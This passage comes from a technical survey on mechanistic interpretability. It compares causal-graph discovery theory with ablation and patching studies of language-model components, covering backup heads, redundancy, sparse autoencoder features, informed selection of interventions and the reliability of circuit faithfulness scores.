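Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed component. If γ is negative, the later component contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten later heads fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. A head already known to lower the leading answer's score had by far the steepest slope. It is one of the 133 "other" heads in the first table, so it may explain part of their shift.

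Gong and colleagues' own data also show a gradual response. As they scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a known backup rose almost evenly, from 0.05 to 0.10. This nearly straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, but it fits both a standing opponent and a backup that fills in for whatever is missing. In the example where the output is a + b − ab, removing B lowers the output by 1 − a, which is linear in the strength of A, even though B does nothing until A weakens.

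The two papers also report different results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues dosed two name movers instead and found no measurable slope for the head in their main analysis, although all ten heads had one when they used a different reference point. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

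If the slope findings are right, researchers might be able to use a model's weights to shortlist compensating components before running any ablations. In the four larger models, the match between the dosed component's output weights and a later component's input weights predicted the ranking of slope sizes fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't show whether the later component opposes or reinforces the signal, and using it requires a known starting component, as conditional co-ablation does.

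## Which results about causal graphs hold for neural networks

A neural network's architecture fixes every arrow in its graph, so researchers don't need experiments to orient them. Theorems about causal graphs can help only if they, or the ideas behind them, also apply to finding which components matter for a behavior and how much.

### Two different problems

The two problems also differ in what an experimenter can do and what can go wrong:

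| | Learning a causal graph | Studying a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Links and directions | At least partly unknown | Known from the architecture |
| Goal | Find the direction of each arrow | Find which components matter, and how much |
| Interventions | Often limited to a few variables | Any set of components, at exact values |
| Noise | Results vary between samples | None on a fixed prompt |
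| Hidden common causes | Possible, though most theorems assume none | None on a fixed prompt |
| Cost of a test | Can differ greatly between variables | About one forward pass for any target |
| Gradients | Unavailable | One backward pass covers every component |
| Faithfulness | Fails when influences cancel | Also fails when components back each other up |
| Forced values | Their effects are usually the point | May show little about normal runs |

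Several of these differences make experiments on networks easier. Every activation is determined by the prompt and the weights, so no unrecorded cause can affect it. Designs that avoid hard-to-test variables help little when every test takes about the same effort. Limits on the number of rounds also matter less when a result takes seconds instead of weeks.

Redundancy makes the experiments harder to interpret. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations (2026)* concludes that ablation and patching measure different quantities, which often differ when components are redundant. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score for "Paris" over "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt and subtract 3 on the Colosseum prompt. Ablating one head on the first prompt lowers the score from 6 to 3, so the model still answers "Paris". Patching that head's value into the second prompt raises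 the score from −6 to 0, so the model no longer favors either answer. A head may therefore be important even if ablating it doesn't change the answer, and a large patching effect doesn't show that the head is necessary.

Forcing a component to a value causes a different problem, because it can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. A doctor testing a drug wants to know what the drug does, but a researcher who ablates a head wants to know how the model works without interference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, with no reason to be neutral. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models (2026)* instead gives each neuron its value on an alternative input, and states that this avoids activations unlike any the model normally produces. That is true of each value individually, but when a researcher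 replaces many components together, the combination may be one that no prompt would produce.

### What carries over

| Result about causal graphs | What carries over to networks |
|---|---|
| Separating systems | The theorem, if exactly one component matters; otherwise the idea |
| Clique-separator search | Only the idea of narrowing the search |
| Greedy choice on a fixed budget | The method, without its guarantee |
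| Stopping rules | The statistical theorems, without the parts about graphs |
| Expected information gain | The formula, if the researcher can supply the probabilities |

**Separating systems.** Suppose exactly one component matters and ablating it always does visible damage. A fixed set of masks then identifies it if and only if, for every two components, at least one mask ablates one but not the other. Such a set is called a separating system. For example, two masks can distinguish four components labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, where each digit shows whether the corresponding mask ablates that component. If both masks cause damage, component 11 is the one that matters. But if two components may matter, 01 and 10 together would produce the same result, so the design needs more masks. With 1,024 heads labeled this way, each mask would also ablate 512 of them, which would probably break the model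 whichever head mattered.

**Clique-separator search** saves experiments because Meek's rules orient edges that no experiment has cut. No such rules exist for the effect sizes of attention heads, since one head's effect doesn't logically determine another's. Researchers can still move from broad tests to narrow ones. For example, *Slaying the Hydra (2026)* trains a score for every head by switching on large sets of heads at first and smaller sets later. But the proof that clique-separator search uses close to the minimum number of interventions doesn't apply to this method.

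**Greedy choice.** The guarantee that greedy selection orients at least 63% as many edges as the best plan depends on diminishing returns. Ablating redundant components has increasing returns. In the earlier example with heads A and B, ablating A alone does not lower accuracy, but ablating A after B lowers it by 40 points. The guarantee therefore does not cover a greedy search for the most damaging set of heads, though the search may still work well.

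**Stopping rules.** The lower bound behind track-and-stop is a general statistical result that applies to any list of explanations that each predict a probability distribution for every experiment. Researchers rarely have such a list for a neural network. The bandit rule that Ghorbani and Zou used to find the highest-scoring neurons needs only bounded scores and random samples. Its confidence guarantee doesn't depend on a causal graph, so it is one of the few results here that researchers can apply directly to networks.

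**Expected information gain.** The formula for expected information gain works for any uncertain quantity. If one of eight heads matters and each is equally likely, ablating one head gives 0.54 bits and ablating four gives 1 bit. However, 1,024 heads have about 10^308 subsets, and the researcher must also predict the effect of ablating each subset together with others. Considering only a shortlist of explanations makes the calculation possible, but it can lead to the wrong experiments if the shortlist is wrong.

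### When the variables are unknown

The wiring between heads or neurons may be the wrong graph to study. Many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers don't know in advance which features influence which. *The Quest for the Right Mediator (2024)* warns that important variables are harder to find when any direction in a layer's activation space is a candidate, because the candidates then form a continuous set.

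Even so, the bounds on orienting edges rarely help, because the order of the layers already determines which way an edge can point. A feature in layer 5 can influence one in layer 6, but not the reverse, and features read from the same activation don't influence each other. The researcher still has to find out which links exist and how strong they are. Features that span several layers are an exception. If one spans layers 3 to 8 and another spans layers 5 to 10, influence could run either way, or both ways. Most of the orientation theorems assume no feedback loops, so they wouldn't cover influence that runs both ways.

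Using learned features can also bring back hidden common causes. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million learned features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The part of the activation that the features leave out still affects later layers, so a graph of the features alone can have hidden common causes.

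*Causal Abstraction (2023)* provides a framework for testing whether a network implements a simpler, high-level causal model that people can understand. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adding 17 and 25 stores the carried 1 at a particular location. The researcher can replace the value there with the one from 13 + 25, which has no carry, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. *Causal Abstraction* calls this an interchange intervention and uses the term as a synonym for activation patching.

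The orientation theorems could in principle apply to such variables if the researcher knew where each variable was, could set it without disturbing the others, could rule out hidden causes, and started from the right essential graph. But knowing where the variables are usually reveals their order too, since information flows from earlier layers to later ones. Finding the variables is the harder problem. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the best method for locating high-level variables had to be trained on examples of the target variable, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

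### Discovery from interventions alone

Researchers who don't know which links exist need a method that finds links as well as directions. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) show how to do this without an essential graph in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. They replace ordinary faithfulness with intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which requires that setting A changes the distribution of C whenever a direct arrow is the only route from A to C. The same must hold when the experimenter blocks other routes by holding variables fixed.

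Their method has two stages:

1. Set each variable alone and record which others change. If A changes B and B changes C, list A as a possible cause of C even if C didn't change when A was set.
2. For each possible cause of a variable, hold the variable's other possible causes fixed and set the one in question. If the variable doesn't change, remove the arrow.

In the earlier example, W influences Z through X and through Y, and the two routes cancel. Setting W changes X and Y but not Z. Setting X or Y changes Z, so stage 1 still lists W as a possible cause of Z. In stage 2, the researcher holds X and Y fixed and sets W. Z doesn't change, so W has no direct arrow to Z. The method recovers the correct graph, although W and Z looked independent.

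In linear systems, a strong version of the condition requires only that every arrow have strength at least λ. The share of possible systems that violate it grows at most in proportion to λ times the number of arrows. The corresponding version of ordinary faithfulness also rules out near-cancellations, so more systems violate it.

The weaker assumption requires many more experiments. For n variables, the method needs on the order of n² interventions, some of which may set n − 1 variables at once. With 1,024 variables, stage 2 may have to test 523,776 possible arrows, whereas ten experiments can orient a complete graph of that size if the researcher already knows the links. If each intervention can set at most k variables, the method may keep false arrows that can only be ruled out by holding k or more variables fixed.

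Mazaheri and colleagues simulated graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows. When interventions shifted variables by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the unrestricted method made about four errors per graph, and two other methods that also used independence tests made more. When the shift was only one standard deviation, all the methods did about equally well. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because only the new method could request extra interventions.

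Neural networks can meet the new condition despite canceling routes, because holding the later layers fixed reveals a head's direct effect. Redundancy, however, violates the condition. In the earlier example with an output of a + b − ab, A and B each have only one route to the output, but setting either one alone to zero doesn't change the output. Stage 1 therefore misses both arrows, and stage 2 can't recover them because it only removes arrows. Adding prompts on which only one of the two is active would solve the problem, if the researcher can find them.

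Evidence from trained networks suggests that redundancy is a practical concern. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer (2026)* reports that ablating a single unit that distinguishes function words from content words had a negligible effect on next-token predictions (less than 0.001 nats). Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits (2026)*, ablating the most important of four heads lowered a task score from 0.84 to 0.60, and ablating all four lowered it to 0.15.

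Neither experiment tests the condition directly, because a component in an early layer can affect the output by many routes. Effects of exactly zero are also unlikely in a large network, so the condition may literally hold. But a researcher with a limited number of prompts needs effects large enough to detect, and redundancy can make them too small. The result for the function-word direction suggests that choosing a better variable can help, since removing a shared direction affects all the units that carry it.

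### Trials of informed selection

Very few researchers have compared informed and uninformed choices of intervention inside a neural network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) reports the most direct test. Tomaszewski built small networks with 24 components whose roles he knew, including three redundant pairs and three complementary pairs, in which both members had to work. A learning program ablated every component alone and up to 56 of the 276 pairs, then predicted the effects of ablating the pairs it hadn't tested.

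As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.034 to 0.015. Across 30 networks, choosing the pairs by an informed rule gave higher errors on average than choosing them at random. The rule favored pairs with similar connections, correlated activity and large separate effects, with some random variation.

This is weak evidence against informed selection in general. The rule ranked all the pairs in advance instead of adapting to the results of earlier pair tests, and it didn't estimate information gain. The measure of success may also have favored random choice, because most of the test pairs didn't interact, and a random sample resembles them more closely than one chosen to find interactions.

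In a separate experiment, Tomaszewski used the same kind of rule to choose 56 pairs in each of 20 networks. He did not compare this rule with random choice. The program correctly predicted the sign of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of complementary pairs. Over all the untested pairs, adding the two separate effects gave better predictions than the program, with an average error of 0.004 against 0.027. The program did better on the pairs he had held back because they interacted, with an error of 0.028 against 0.054. Pair tests are therefore most useful where a researcher has reason to suspect an interaction.

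The results on real language models are mixed. The table shows the reduction in average error from the learned choice of patches that Zhang and colleagues tested, compared with top-down checking at the same total compute over a projected 10,000 prompts. The first number in each cell is for learning from exact patches, and the second is for learning from curvature. A negative number means that the learned choice did worse than top-down checking.

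| Task and model | 16 patches per prompt | 128 patches per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen3-8B | 12% / 17% | 7% / 19% |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | −29% / −39% | 12% / 15% |
| Factual completion, Qwen3-8B | −20% / −17% | 2% / 31% |
| Factual completion, Qwen2.5-7B | −18% / −5% | −2% / 35% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Qwen3-8B | 3% / 2% | 4% / 12% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | 2% / 1% | 3% / 19% |

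Selection based on curvature helped in every case with 128 patches, but with 16 patches both kinds of learned selection could do considerable harm. On factual completion, the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors, so top-down checking was hard to beat. Top-down checking uses the estimates to choose heads, so it is a more demanding baseline than random choice.

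The bandit method of Ghorbani and Zou is the clearest success. It used fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and the two methods' rankings of filters had a correlation of 0.988. But the bandit method estimates importance by sampling the same filters many times, so its success doesn't show that an informed rule would help when each component gets only one or two tests.

Other studies test whether a signal can identify important heads before any ablation. Ablating only those heads can save most of the intervention budget, but only if the signal tracks causal effects. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used such a signal to choose its four heads. Ablating them at an earlier stage of training lowered the task score from 0.98 to 0.40, while ablating a matched set of four other heads did not change it. By contrast, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* selected heads using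 six kinds of descriptive information, and in each case the selected heads were no more important for IOI than random sets of the same size.

None of these trials used expected information gain to choose components, so its advantage on simulated causal graphs remains untested in this setting.

### Influential parts and mechanisms

A small circuit that reproduces a behavior may still not be the mechanism that the model uses. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the usual score for circuits even favors the circuit that behaves most like the model. This score is called faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption about causal graphs. In the main tests, it measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's when everything outside the circuit is set to replacement values.

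The experiments compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models. Each circuit's faithfulness was calculated on one set of prompts and its behavior was tested on another. On three tasks, the behavioral test counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. On the fourth, predicting a later year, it counted valid answers. The behavioral test always used replacement values from other prompts. A pair is misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the behavioral test.

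The table shows how often this happened among circuits found by four search methods. Edge-SP uses gradient training to learn which connections to keep. The average loss is the average difference, in percentage points, between the behavioral scores of the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
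| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

When the replacement values came from other prompts, most of the losses were small. Some of these misrankings may not be errors, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely and still get slightly fewer answers right. That explanation is less plausible for larger losses. When Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing a known one and scored them using zeros as the replacement values, the scores misranked more than half of the pairs on the later-year task, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

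Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can therefore score well because it is robust to the replacements. To test this, the researchers restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

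Replacement values from real prompts didn't prevent the problem, since 49 of the 50 cases that used them were among those corrected. This supports the concern about combinations of values that never occur together. Restoring signals doesn't provide a better score, however, because a restored signal may give the circuit information that it couldn't compute alone. With up to 50 attempts per pair, the search might also reverse some correct rankings.

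Better behavioral scores wouldn't be enough to identify the mechanism either. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks trained to use known circuits. In all ten, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. In one model, the EAP-IG circuits matched on every test prompt and the known circuit on 97.8%, so a researcher choosing by behavior alone would have preferred a circuit other than the one built into the model.

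The right intervention can show which of two causal graphs has the direction of an arrow wrong, but two different circuits can both reproduce the behavior of the known network they belong to. *All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* found that changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. To choose between such circuits, a researcher needs predictions about what each component computes, and interventions for which those predictions differ.
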